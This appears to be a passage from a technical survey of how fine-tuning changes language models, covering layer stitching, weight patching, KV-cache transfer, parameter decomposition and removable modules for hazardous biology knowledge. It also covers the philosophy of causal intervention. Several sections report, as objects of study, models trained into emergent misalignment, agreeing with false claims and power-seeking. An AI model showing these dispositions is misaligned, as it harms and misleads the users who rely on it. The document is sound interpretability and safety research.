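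A large late-layer effect therefore does not show that the late layers need the early layers they were trained with. OpenMath2's interaction may be near zero because the late change works on a wide range of states, or because mathematical training changed the early layers so little that they produce nearly the same states as the base model's. The two late-layer effects cannot distinguish these explanations. The result also depends on the prompts. On a general set of 1,400 prompts, OpenMath2's interaction was −0.54, reliably below zero.

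On the same general prompts, the interaction for seven released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu. Tulu's interaction was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, then 1.73 after preference training. Architecture cannot explain the spread because the descendants share a base, but they differ in data, training methods and amount of training.

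More training does not always raise the interaction. Zhou trained adapters on code and on biomedical text, which improved prediction of those kinds of text by just under 5%. On the general prompts, the interaction was −0.002 for the code adapter and 0.018 for the biomedical adapter. The biomedical adapter's interaction was 0.28 on biomedical prompts.

Several checks support the result for the instruction-tuned pairs. Rotating one model's states to align them with the other's barely changed the interaction, so it does not come from a simple mismatch of coordinates. The interaction was positive in every pair at every cut Zhou tried, from 40% of the depth to the last layer, but its size varied from 1.80 with a cut halfway through to 0.34 when only the last layer came from the tuned model.

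The figure of 1.68 does not describe an average token, because the first disagreement between two models is an unusual position. At random later disagreements, the interaction was only 56% as large. The effect is still large enough to change which token ranks first. Replacing the late layers made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases on base states and in 51% on tuned states.

### Changing only the cue

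To test whether training itself can cause the dependence, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both adapters in a pair learned to answer in four formats (plain text, JSON, XML or with the answer reversed), using the same problems, target responses and training settings. One adapter's prompts named the format in ordinary instructions. The other's used an arbitrary code such as "::DAX::", which meant nothing to the base model.

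Zhou trained each adapter on 1,928 examples, and the test used 468 held-out cases from 117 problems. t⁺ was the first token of the required response, and t⁻ was the wrong token that the base model ranked highest on a prompt without either cue. Zhou repeated the training with three random seeds per model.

| Model and seed | C with familiar instruction | C with new code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
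| Qwen, 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen, 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen, 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama, 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama, 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama, 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The new code raised the interaction by 5.56 logits on average in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Both kinds of adapter used the requested format in at least 99.8% of cases, and their weight changes were similar in size, so neither a failure to learn nor a larger update explains the difference.

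Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already puts the base model in a state the tuned late layers can use, while the model needs tuned early layers to interpret a new code. The experiment fits this account but does not trace the circuit. It shows that two adapters can learn the same responses yet rely differently on early and late layers.

The absolute values are harder to interpret. Five of the six Llama adapters have a negative interaction, which means their late layers have a larger effect on base states than on the adapters' own states. One possible reason is that the early change already promotes the right token, which leaves the late change less to add. Similarly, MLP1 and MLP2 in GPT-2 small each have a smaller effect while the other is in place.

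The size of the shift also depends on the comparison token. Zhou first took this token from each adapter's own prompt, but the two prompts gave the same token in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou switched to the shared prompt before pooling the results. When only the target's logit is used, the shift is 4.13 in Llama but only 2.15 in Qwen, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.06. More than half of the Qwen result therefore comes from the score of the comparison token. With three seeds, two models and one simple task, there is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

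### Where a change is stored and where it shows

Exchanging whole blocks of layers cannot trace a change to a particular component. Copying a single component's output from the tuned run into the base run is more precise, but that output also carries the effects of earlier tuned layers. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead copy the component's weights into the base model, so that the component processes the base model's activations.

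The invented two-layer network, in which fine-tuning changed only layer 1 and raised the final state from 6 to 12, shows the difference.

| What the base model receives | Final state | Share of the change recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1's output from the tuned run | 12 | 100% |
| Layer 1's tuned weights | 12 | 100% |
| Layer 2's output from the tuned run | 11 | 83% |
| Layer 2's tuned weights | 6 | 0% |

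Patching in layer 2's output recovers most of the change, although training never altered that layer, because the changed weights are in layer 1. In general, if a component applies a function f to its input x, activation patching inserts f_tuned(x_tuned), while weight patching makes the base model compute f_tuned(x_base).

Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following in pairs of Llama models. For an attention head they copied the weights that form its queries and its output, and for an MLP neuron all the weights into and out of it. They did not score the text directly. They first found an "instruction vector", the average difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it. A component's score is then

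E(c) = average of [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

where F is the similarity between the stream at a chosen position and layer and the instruction vector. A score of 1 would mean that one component's weights recover the whole difference.

For an instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. When Sun and colleagues traced what feeds the 20 highest-ranked heads in the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching had also selected an average of 51% of the neurons they found. They conclude that early neurons carry the change and middle-layer heads collect and route the resulting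 signal.

However, the method may favour early components. Their inputs differ little between the two models, so their tuned weights receive roughly the inputs they were trained on. A late component's tuned weights receive base-model activations unlike those they were trained on, so a change that works only on tuned activations scores close to zero. Sun and colleagues also found that early neurons act collectively and that performance collapses abruptly once enough of them are gone, so scores for single neurons miss part of their effect. Their analysis covers only the six instructions for which they found a reliable instruction vector.

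Even a clear change in activations may not explain an improvement. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to answer questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. The adapter also sharpened a circular arrangement of numbers in the residual stream. A second adapter, trained only to sharpen such circles, reached 73.3%. But copying the sharpened circles from either adapted model into the base raised accuracy only to 37.3%, no better than copying random directions. Copying the 16 directions in which the adapted and base models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles had therefore also changed something else the model needed to answer correctly.

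### Which behaviours move with the KV cache

When a transformer writes an answer, its attention layers at each new position read two vectors from every earlier position. The key determines how much attention that earlier position receives, and the value holds the information it passes on. Software stores both in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache.

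Loos and Eberle exchanged this cache between a model with a LoRA adapter and the same model without it. If the unmodified model shows the trained behaviour when it uses the adapted model's cache, the adapter's effect on the processing of earlier tokens is enough to produce that behaviour. If the behaviour requires the adapter's weights during generation, the unmodified model should not show it.

They trained adapters for 12 tasks on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The "base" in these experiments is already an instruction-tuned chat model.

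| Trained behaviour | Unmodified model reads tuned cache | Tuned model reads unmodified cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as answering in German or in lowercase | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions, such as agreeing with false claims | Appears to a substantial degree | Mostly disappears |
| Capabilities, such as extracting records as JSON or transcribing pronunciation | Mostly fails to appear | Mostly remains |

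Training Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice made 7.2% of its answers to other questions harmful, a side effect called emergent misalignment. The unmodified model gave no harmful answers by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were harmful when it read the fine-tuned model's cache throughout.

The split may arise because the tuned cache acts like an instruction that triggers an ability the unmodified model already has. A suitable prompt could produce all of the conventions in that model. Most of the transfer came from a few positions, chiefly in the system prompt and the markers around the user's message. Because these tokens were the same in every training example, fine-tuning could easily have introduced a change there that affects everything after them.

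In a model trained differently, the capabilities could depend on the cache. Researchers can optimise a cache to carry reasoning skills, so the result shows only what ordinary fine-tuning puts in a cache and doesn't establish a limit on what a cache can hold.

Training settings also affect where a behaviour is located. At the standard learning rate, the German-speaking Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it read the unmodified cache. At a rate 20 times higher, it still gave 86% of its answers in German. The effect was stronger with full fine-tuning at its highest tested rate, where the tuned model answered almost entirely in German, but the unmodified model gave only 21% of its answers in German when it read the tuned cache. The location of the capabilities changed less. Even at ten times the standard rate, the unmodified model produced no correct JSON records or sentence parses when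 it read the tuned cache.

### Stitching in both directions

Activation stitching exchanges the entire residual stream at one layer. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) insert the base model's stream into the fine-tuned model at every position, including those of the tokens it generates. This is the same as running the base model's layers up to that point and the fine-tuned model's layers afterwards. They do this one layer at a time in thirteen pairs of models.

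In most cases the tuned models returned to their earlier behaviour while many tuned layers were still running. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of general questions. Inserting the original model's residual stream at layer 19 of 48 lowered this to 13.5%, and inserting it at layer 20 lowered it to 5.0%. Some reversal is inevitable, because an insertion at the last layer leaves almost nothing of the tuned model, so the informative result is how early the reversal happens.

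If replacing the first 20 tuned layers with base layers reverses a behaviour, that does not show that those layers alone store it, because the later layers may contain a necessary change that has no effect without the earlier one. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also ran tuned early layers with base late layers. For tests of power-seeking and truthfulness, the behaviour switched at nearly the same depth in both directions, as it would if the early layers contained the change. For emergent misalignment, replacing the first 17 or fewer layers with base layers removed the behaviour, but adding tuned layers to the base model produced it only when most of the layers were tuned.

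In terms of the four-cell test, there is then a range of depths at which both hybrids behave like the base model and only the fully tuned network misbehaves. Nearly all of the effect at those depths is interaction, so it cannot be attributed to either half alone.

Stitching can also bring in the answer from the original model. Sharma and Trivedi studied models trained to lose knowledge of a restricted subject. One answered 31% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and inserting the original model's stream at layer 6 raised this to 63%. The inserted activations carried the answer, so the gain doesn't show that the later layers had kept the knowledge. When the original model saw the same question with the options in a different order, the stitched model chose the letter that was correct for the original model's version 61% of the time, and the letter correct for its own version only 13% of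 the time.

### Effects peculiar to hybrid networks

A hybrid's late layers were not trained on the states they receive, so its behaviour may reflect this mismatch and reveal little about either parent. The strongest evidence for this concern comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which asked language models whether German textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. The score, d′, measures how well a model's preferences separate the two groups. It is zero at chance and negative if the model ranks them the wrong way round.

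For a model called Apertus, Laubrock combined the base version with the version after supervised fine-tuning, cutting after layer 8 of 32.

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Base early layers** | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| **Tuned early layers** | −0.50 | −0.04 |

The hybrid with tuned early layers did worse than either parent, but a hybrid with only the first layer from the tuned model scored 0.73, better than both. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids scored reliably outside the range between their parents' scores, as did four of 18 hybrids of another model, OLMo 2.

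Changing only the early layers lowers d′ by 0.93, changing only the late layers raises it by 0.16, and the interaction adds 0.30, for a total change of −0.47. Another possible interpretation is therefore that the tuned late layers offset part of the damage done by the tuned early layers, in which case the hybrid shows two opposing effects of real training. But the hybrid also gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.39, compared with 0.68 and 0.83 in its parents, which suggests some disruption. The four scores are not enough to distinguish opposing training effects from disruption, and C would include both.

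Laubrock repeated the stitching on a task that fine-tuning had hardly changed, judging whether factual statements are true. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of their parents, so stitching does not disturb every judgment. The comparison is not decisive, because the models were good at judging facts but close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that the right control would be another near-chance judgment that training had not changed, but did not run one.

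Loos and Eberle also found disruption when they made models tuned for sentence parsing read the unmodified cache throughout, with 17% to 41% of the answers falling into repetitive loops. Sharma and Trivedi used full fine-tuning to teach a Llama model one behaviour. Where base activations stopped that behaviour, the hybrid mostly produced degenerate text instead of returning to the base model's behaviour. A score based only on the loss of the trained behaviour would count such a breakdown as a successful reversal.

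Sharma and Trivedi replaced the difference between the two models' activations with random noise of the same size, or with the same difference rotated at random. In the cases they tested, the trained behaviour persisted under both controls, but the real base activations weakened or removed it. The size of the disturbance therefore does not explain this effect, though a mismatch specific to the base model's states still could.

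Hybrids are easier to interpret when fine-tuning has made a large difference. Before fine-tuning, Apertus ranked negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.87. Fine-tuning raised this to 4.15, the maximum measurable score. Laubrock found that combining the first 8 tuned layers with the base model's late layers gave 1.21, and using the first 12 gave the full 4.15. The base model's late layers could therefore use the repaired states without being fine-tuned themselves. Because no hybrid can score above 4.15, this test cannot detect an overshoot, but a disturbance of the size seen with the textbook summaries could not produce a gain of five points.

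## Separating functions that share the same weights

Moving a layer from one model to another moves everything that layer does. Weight patching is more precise, but it still copies all the functions of a head or neuron together, and a head such as 9.9 in GPT-2 small has many. To isolate one function, a researcher has to divide the weights themselves, and dividing a matrix into its individual entries usually doesn't work.

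### Two functions in one matrix

Suppose a matrix has to perform two functions. Function A turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), and function B turns (1, −1) into (2, −2). Only one 2 × 2 matrix does both:

W = [3 1; 1 3]

The semicolon separates the rows. Setting any entry to zero damages both functions.

| Entry set to zero | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| Top left | (1, 4) | (−1, −2) |
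| Top right | (3, 4) | (3, −2) |
| Bottom left | (4, 3) | (2, −3) |
| Bottom right | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |

The functions come apart if we write W as a sum of two matrices:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The matrix of twos turns A's input into (4, 4) and B's input into (0, 0). The other matrix turns A's input into (0, 0) and B's input into (2, −2). Subtracting either matrix from W changes all four entries of W, but removes one function and leaves the other intact.

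Both matrices have rank one, so each can be written as a product uvᵀ of two vectors. Multiplying an input by such a matrix gives u scaled by the dot product of the input with v. For the matrix of twos, u is (2, 2) and v is (1, 1).

The split is exact because the two inputs are perpendicular. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but networks often represent more than n features, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. When one feature is present with strength 1, projecting onto its own direction gives 1, and projecting onto each of the other two gives −½. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes those errors. When two features are present with strength 1, projecting onto either one's direction gives only 1 − ½ = ½. Superposition therefore works best for features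 that rarely occur together.

### Learning the pieces by random ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a method (SPD) for finding such pieces in a trained network. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and approximates each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so functions in superposition can each have their own. For every input, small auxiliary networks estimate the importance g_c of each piece, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (fully needed). Training then repeats three steps:

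1. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each piece and set its strength to m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c. A fully needed piece keeps its full strength, and an unneeded one gets a random strength.
2. Run the network with the weights Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ in place of W.
3. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce three things: the gap between the sum of the pieces and W, the change in the network's output, and the total importance.

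A second version of the output test weakens pieces in only one layer at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy.

In the 2 × 2 example, this procedure favors the split into A and B. On A's input, the output stays at (4, 4) whatever the strength of B's piece, so only A's piece is needed. Splitting W into its two columns also gives pieces that sum to W, but scaling the second column by m changes the output on A's input to (3 + m, 1 + 3m). Both columns are then needed on both inputs, which doubles the total importance.

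Setting the unneeded pieces to random strengths is a stricter test than removing them all together. Two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone ruins the output. A method that only removed them together would wrongly classify both as unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks, some of which had a known correct decomposition. One network passes five features through two dimensions, and each column of its weight matrix handles one feature. SPD had 20 pieces available and used five. Those five matched the columns in direction, with an average cosine of 1.000, and had 99.3% of their length. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing. In a network with 40 features and ten dimensions, the average cosine was again 1.000. An earlier method had found pieces about 10% too short in both networks.

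Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. SPD split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, each spread over many neurons. It split the output matrix into 50 pieces that were all active together, which the researchers count as one large component. They had not known beforehand how the output matrix should be split, and the earlier method had split it into 100 pieces, so the output result is weaker evidence that SPD finds real functions.

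The result also depends on how strongly training penalises importance. When the penalty was too small, several pieces served each function. When it was too large, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per function and the network's output became less accurate. That loss of accuracy gives some warning that the penalty is too large, even when the right answer is unknown. In deeper toy networks, the results varied with the random starting point.

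*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to small transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. Its evidence that the pieces are faithful comes largely from ablations, because the true mechanism is hard to establish even in a toy transformer.

### Decomposing a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), published by the company Goodfire in May 2026, extended decomposition to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. It divided 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings, into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these were ever active, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

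Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. Besides drawing random strengths, it searches for the permitted strengths that change the output most, and trains the pieces to keep that change small. It also penalises pieces that are needed for many inputs, which makes a single piece less likely to combine unrelated functions.

Braun and colleagues checked faithfulness by measuring how well the model predicts new text when they weaken or remove the unneeded pieces. The last column of the table shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

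| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unneeded pieces removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The losses look close, but without the pieces marked as unneeded, the model predicts text only as well as the original did after about an eighth of its training. Those pieces therefore still do something useful together. Braun and colleagues point out that an earlier method recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though such different models are hard to compare.

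A larger problem is that some combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces can ruin the output. When the adversary searched over the strengths of these pieces, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions reached 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320.

For the prompt "The princess lost", the number of pieces found depends heavily on the test. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her" when every other piece is absent. Six pieces were enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the complete model because the pieces that favor other words were gone. But when the adversary set the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The set found when it also had to withstand the adversary had 150 pieces, which kept the probability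 at 0.443. A small set of pieces can therefore produce an answer without fully explaining how the model produces it.

Braun and colleagues also edited one piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, changing its output vector so that the model would complete the emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but an adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit did, but was no better on text in general. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few specialised pieces.

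They doubt that complete robustness to the adversary is the right goal, because an adversary can combine small, random effects of unused pieces into a large effect even if no normal input does so. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that researchers might realistically perform, but they have no general rule for how much robustness is enough.

### Weights that no function needs

Superposition produces such random effects because weights that share a small space can't all be set independently. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples in a one-layer transformer with 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

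A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. For example, multiplying the embedding and output matrices gives the direct effect of each current token on the score of each possible next token. In the model studied, there are about 16.8 million of these effects, but the two matrices have only 2.1 million entries, so training cannot adjust each effect independently.

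When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN" and has to predict the final "E", its current token is "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call such a weight interference, meaning that it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Virtual weights can be scored by effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and by helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh its effect. A weight's size therefore does not reliably show whether it has a function.

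Removing the least effective 70% of the model's 331 million virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, with no clear boundary between function and interference. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, so removing interference does not leave a small, readable network.

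A researcher also cannot delete the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the actual transformer, because it is a product of matrices that other connections share. No edit to the original weights removes it alone. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the pieces that parameter decomposition produces, since those pieces also pass information through the residual stream.

### Whether the pieces are found or imposed

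The weights alone do not determine a set of pieces. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) gives the general reason. If the columns of U and V hold the vectors of the pieces, so that W = UVᵀ, then any invertible matrix L gives another set with the same sum:

(UL)(VL⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = ULL⁻¹Vᵀ = UVᵀ = W

Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular and ordering the pieces by size generally removes the ambiguity. This would recover A and B in the 2 × 2 example, but only because their vectors happen to be perpendicular. It cannot give more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so it fails in superposition.

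SPD and VPD choose between possible sets of pieces by how many pieces each input needs, so the decomposition they choose depends on the inputs. If the matrix W received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would need one column of W but both of the pieces for A and B, so the columns would be the better decomposition. When all inputs need several pieces together, this count doesn't favor any one set. For example, SPD correctly split a 2 × 2 identity matrix into two pieces, but many other pairs would do equally well.

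Evidence from the language model is mixed. Braun and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available pieces, and the number in use barely changed. If the method produced extra pieces just because more were available, the number in use should have grown, as it did for transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of features.

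The longer report on the same project, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), compares decompositions from different random starting points. It matches each piece in one decomposition to the most similar piece in another. The average cosine similarity between matched pieces was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, so their features were more consistent by this measure.

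A cosine of 0.28 is better than it looks, because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of the similarities of their input and output vectors, which averaged 0.52 and 0.48 when compared separately. Still, the pieces clearly differ between runs. According to the report, there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set. If so, a claim about what one piece contributes is specific to a particular decomposition, and is more convincing if it also holds in others.

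### How pieces depend on each other

Dividing the weights does not make the functions independent. An attention score, for example, is a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Leaving out the adjustment for position, it is

score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y)

where x is the residual stream at the current position and y the stream at an earlier one. A query piece contributes nothing if no key piece matches it.

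Braun and colleagues found a query piece that responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". Removing it usually matters only when "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, because two key pieces that match it respond to those words. After "she" or "they", the query piece responds just as it does elsewhere, but removing it usually makes no difference. The decomposition shows that the query piece's effect depends on the key pieces, but does not eliminate that dependence.

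Some apparent interactions come from the choice of output measure. In the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate losses add up to 0.693, but the joint loss is 0.501. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the sum of the separate losses and the joint loss are both about 3.2. The two pieces therefore act almost independently on the log-odds, and nearly all of the interaction comes from measuring probabilities.

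Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose either of two pieces, such as a head and its backup, is enough to produce an output. If the method marks one as needed, it can weaken the other without affecting the output, and the penalty on total importance discourages it from marking both. It could then give one piece an importance of 1 and the other 0, even though the reverse would fit the output equally well.

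### Training a function into a removable part

A developer can also decide during training where a function will be stored. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that limits which weights each training example can change, so that the model learns particular material in a chosen region.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. They reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each block for the material they wanted to remove, and trained the model by these rules:

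| Training text | Reserved part while the model runs | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as material to remove | Active | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Set to zero | All others |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved part to zero. Zeroing part of an ordinary network can damage it, but here the other weights have already learned to process ordinary text without the reserved part.

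The first experiment used a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove. Even when a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the weights outside the part reserved for Spanish learned only as much from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of that amount. The unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved part even without a label to direct it there, because that part already handled Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

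In a second experiment, they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without those articles. The removal also slowed learning of everything else by 5–6%. The researchers then trained the model on biology again to see whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. It needed 92 million biology tokens to match a normal model, about as many as models that had never trained on biology articles. A model treated with RMU, which disrupts activations on the unwanted material after training, needed only 13 million.

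*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several modules that developers can switch on or off. Across a range of sizes, the resulting models closely matched models trained separately on filtered data. A method based on LoRA adapters also matched them closely. The modules also worked in combination and worked better with incomplete labels, though according to the paper these advantages need further study. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the results as preliminary and has not applied the method to its production models.

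These methods require training a model from scratch, so they do not show where an existing model stores biology. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead started with pretrained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the researchers copied the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. They trained the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, then removed the copies. Because some hazardous knowledge remained in the other weights, they also applied RMU to those.

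For the model Intern-S2, they report accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology in all four combinations. Guessing would score 25%.

| | Added experts removed | Added experts present |
|---|---|---|
| **Other weights before RMU** | 64.3% | 79.4% |
| **Other weights after RMU** | 29.6% | 61.9% |

Removing the added experts lowers accuracy by 15.1 points before the cleanup and by 32.3 points after it. The added experts and the other weights held some of the same knowledge, so the experts mattered more once the cleanup had removed it from the other weights. Removing the same number of original experts at random left accuracy at 78.9%, so the 15.1-point fall comes from these particular experts. That fall is less than half of the drop from 79.4% to 29.6% caused by the cleanup and the removal together, which shows how much knowledge the move had left in the other weights.

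In another model, Qwen3.5, removing the added experts after the cleanup lowered the score from 80.8% to 32.4%, while the general knowledge score fell by only 2.9 points. After further training on ordinary instructions, the score without the experts rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated only with RMU. Jin and colleagues kept the experts attached during this training and removed them afterwards, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge the model regained. The result therefore applies to a developer who trains the complete model before release. It does not show what would happen if someone trained the released model, which lacks those experts.

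## Whether an intervention can change one factor alone

When researchers patch a head, exchange a layer or remove a set of experts, they attribute the resulting change in behaviour to the component they changed. That is a mistake if the same intervention also changed something else that affects the output. Philosophers have worked out conditions that rule out this mistake, but some argue that no intervention on a whole and its parts can meet them.

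### Woodward's conditions

According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that an intervention I on X has to meet:

1. I alone sets the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
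4. I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. If taking a pill speeds recovery regardless of what it contains, then giving patients the drug affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug itself. An experimenter who sets a barometer's needle to match the outside air pressure violates the third. The needle will still predict storms, but only because the pressure both causes the storms and determines where the experimenter sets the needle.

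The effect of changing X is then the difference between two outcomes with the background held fixed, as in Northcott's formula.

The variables must also meet a condition that Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, calls independent fixability. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting all the others to any of theirs. Logic, mathematics and the meanings of the variables must allow every such combination, even if causal laws do not. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly fail this test, because nobody can do the second without the first. The activations of two neurons and their average also fail, because if the activations are 2 and 4, no experiment can make the average anything but 3.

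A component can be part of a larger system and still meet the requirement. Woodward's example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, in which the voltage across a cell's membrane affects the ion channels embedded in it, and the channels' currents affect the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels did, and other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp is on. Although the channels are parts of the membrane, the membrane's voltage and the channels' conductance are separate variables that can be set independently.

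Although an adapter is part of a fine-tuned model, a researcher can hold the activations entering an adapted matrix at recorded values while varying the adapter's output, or hold that output fixed while varying the activations. By Woodward's test, this makes the two distinct enough for one to affect the other.

### Why a whole and its parts change together

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part's activity helps make up the activity of a whole. It does if intervening on the part changes the whole and intervening on the whole changes the part. A car's engine passes the test because easing off the accelerator slows the car, and adding friction to the car makes the engine work harder.

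Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, argue that no intervention of the kind Craver requires can exist:

1. Suppose that some cause changes the activity of the whole.
2. The whole cannot change unless at least one of its constituents changes too.
3. The same cause therefore also changes a constituent.
4. The whole and the constituent overlap in space and time, so neither change can cause the other.
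5. The cause must therefore reach the whole and the constituent by separate paths.

This breaks the condition that an intervention on the whole may affect the part only through the whole. An intervention that breaks this condition is called fat-handed because it changes several factors at once. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that Craver's test, combined with Woodward's theory, implies either that nothing is a constituent of anything or that constitution is a kind of causation.

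The argument works only if the whole is distinct from its parts but cannot change unless they do. Someone who thinks the car's motion is the same thing as the motion of its parts would reject the fifth step, because there would then be only one thing to change.

An intervention can change the parts without changing the whole if it switches between two arrangements of the parts that produce the same state of the whole. But because the whole stays the same, the experiment gives no evidence about which parts make it up.

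### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Fat-handed interventions, which change several factors at once, also limit what can be inferred from the results. Suppose that every manipulation that changes a whole also changes three of its parts. The parts may constitute the whole, or each manipulation may have several separate effects. Baumgartner and Casini point out that both explanations predict the same correlations under the same manipulations, so the data cannot show which is correct.

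Under ideal conditions, an experimenter can test a causal claim by changing the cause, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the effect follows. No experiment can decisively test a claim about constitution in this way, because the manipulation itself introduces confounding.

Baumgartner and Casini therefore propose an inference to the best explanation, which they call the No De-Coupling theory. Researchers look for a cause that changes the whole without changing any part in the proposed set. They also remove redundant members from the set. For example, a car's air conditioning starts and stops with the engine, but leaving it out of the set does not break the link between the car's motion and the remaining parts. If every attempt to separate the whole from the set fails, constitution, unlike coincidence, explains the failure. The conclusion is always provisional because a later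 experiment might still separate the two.

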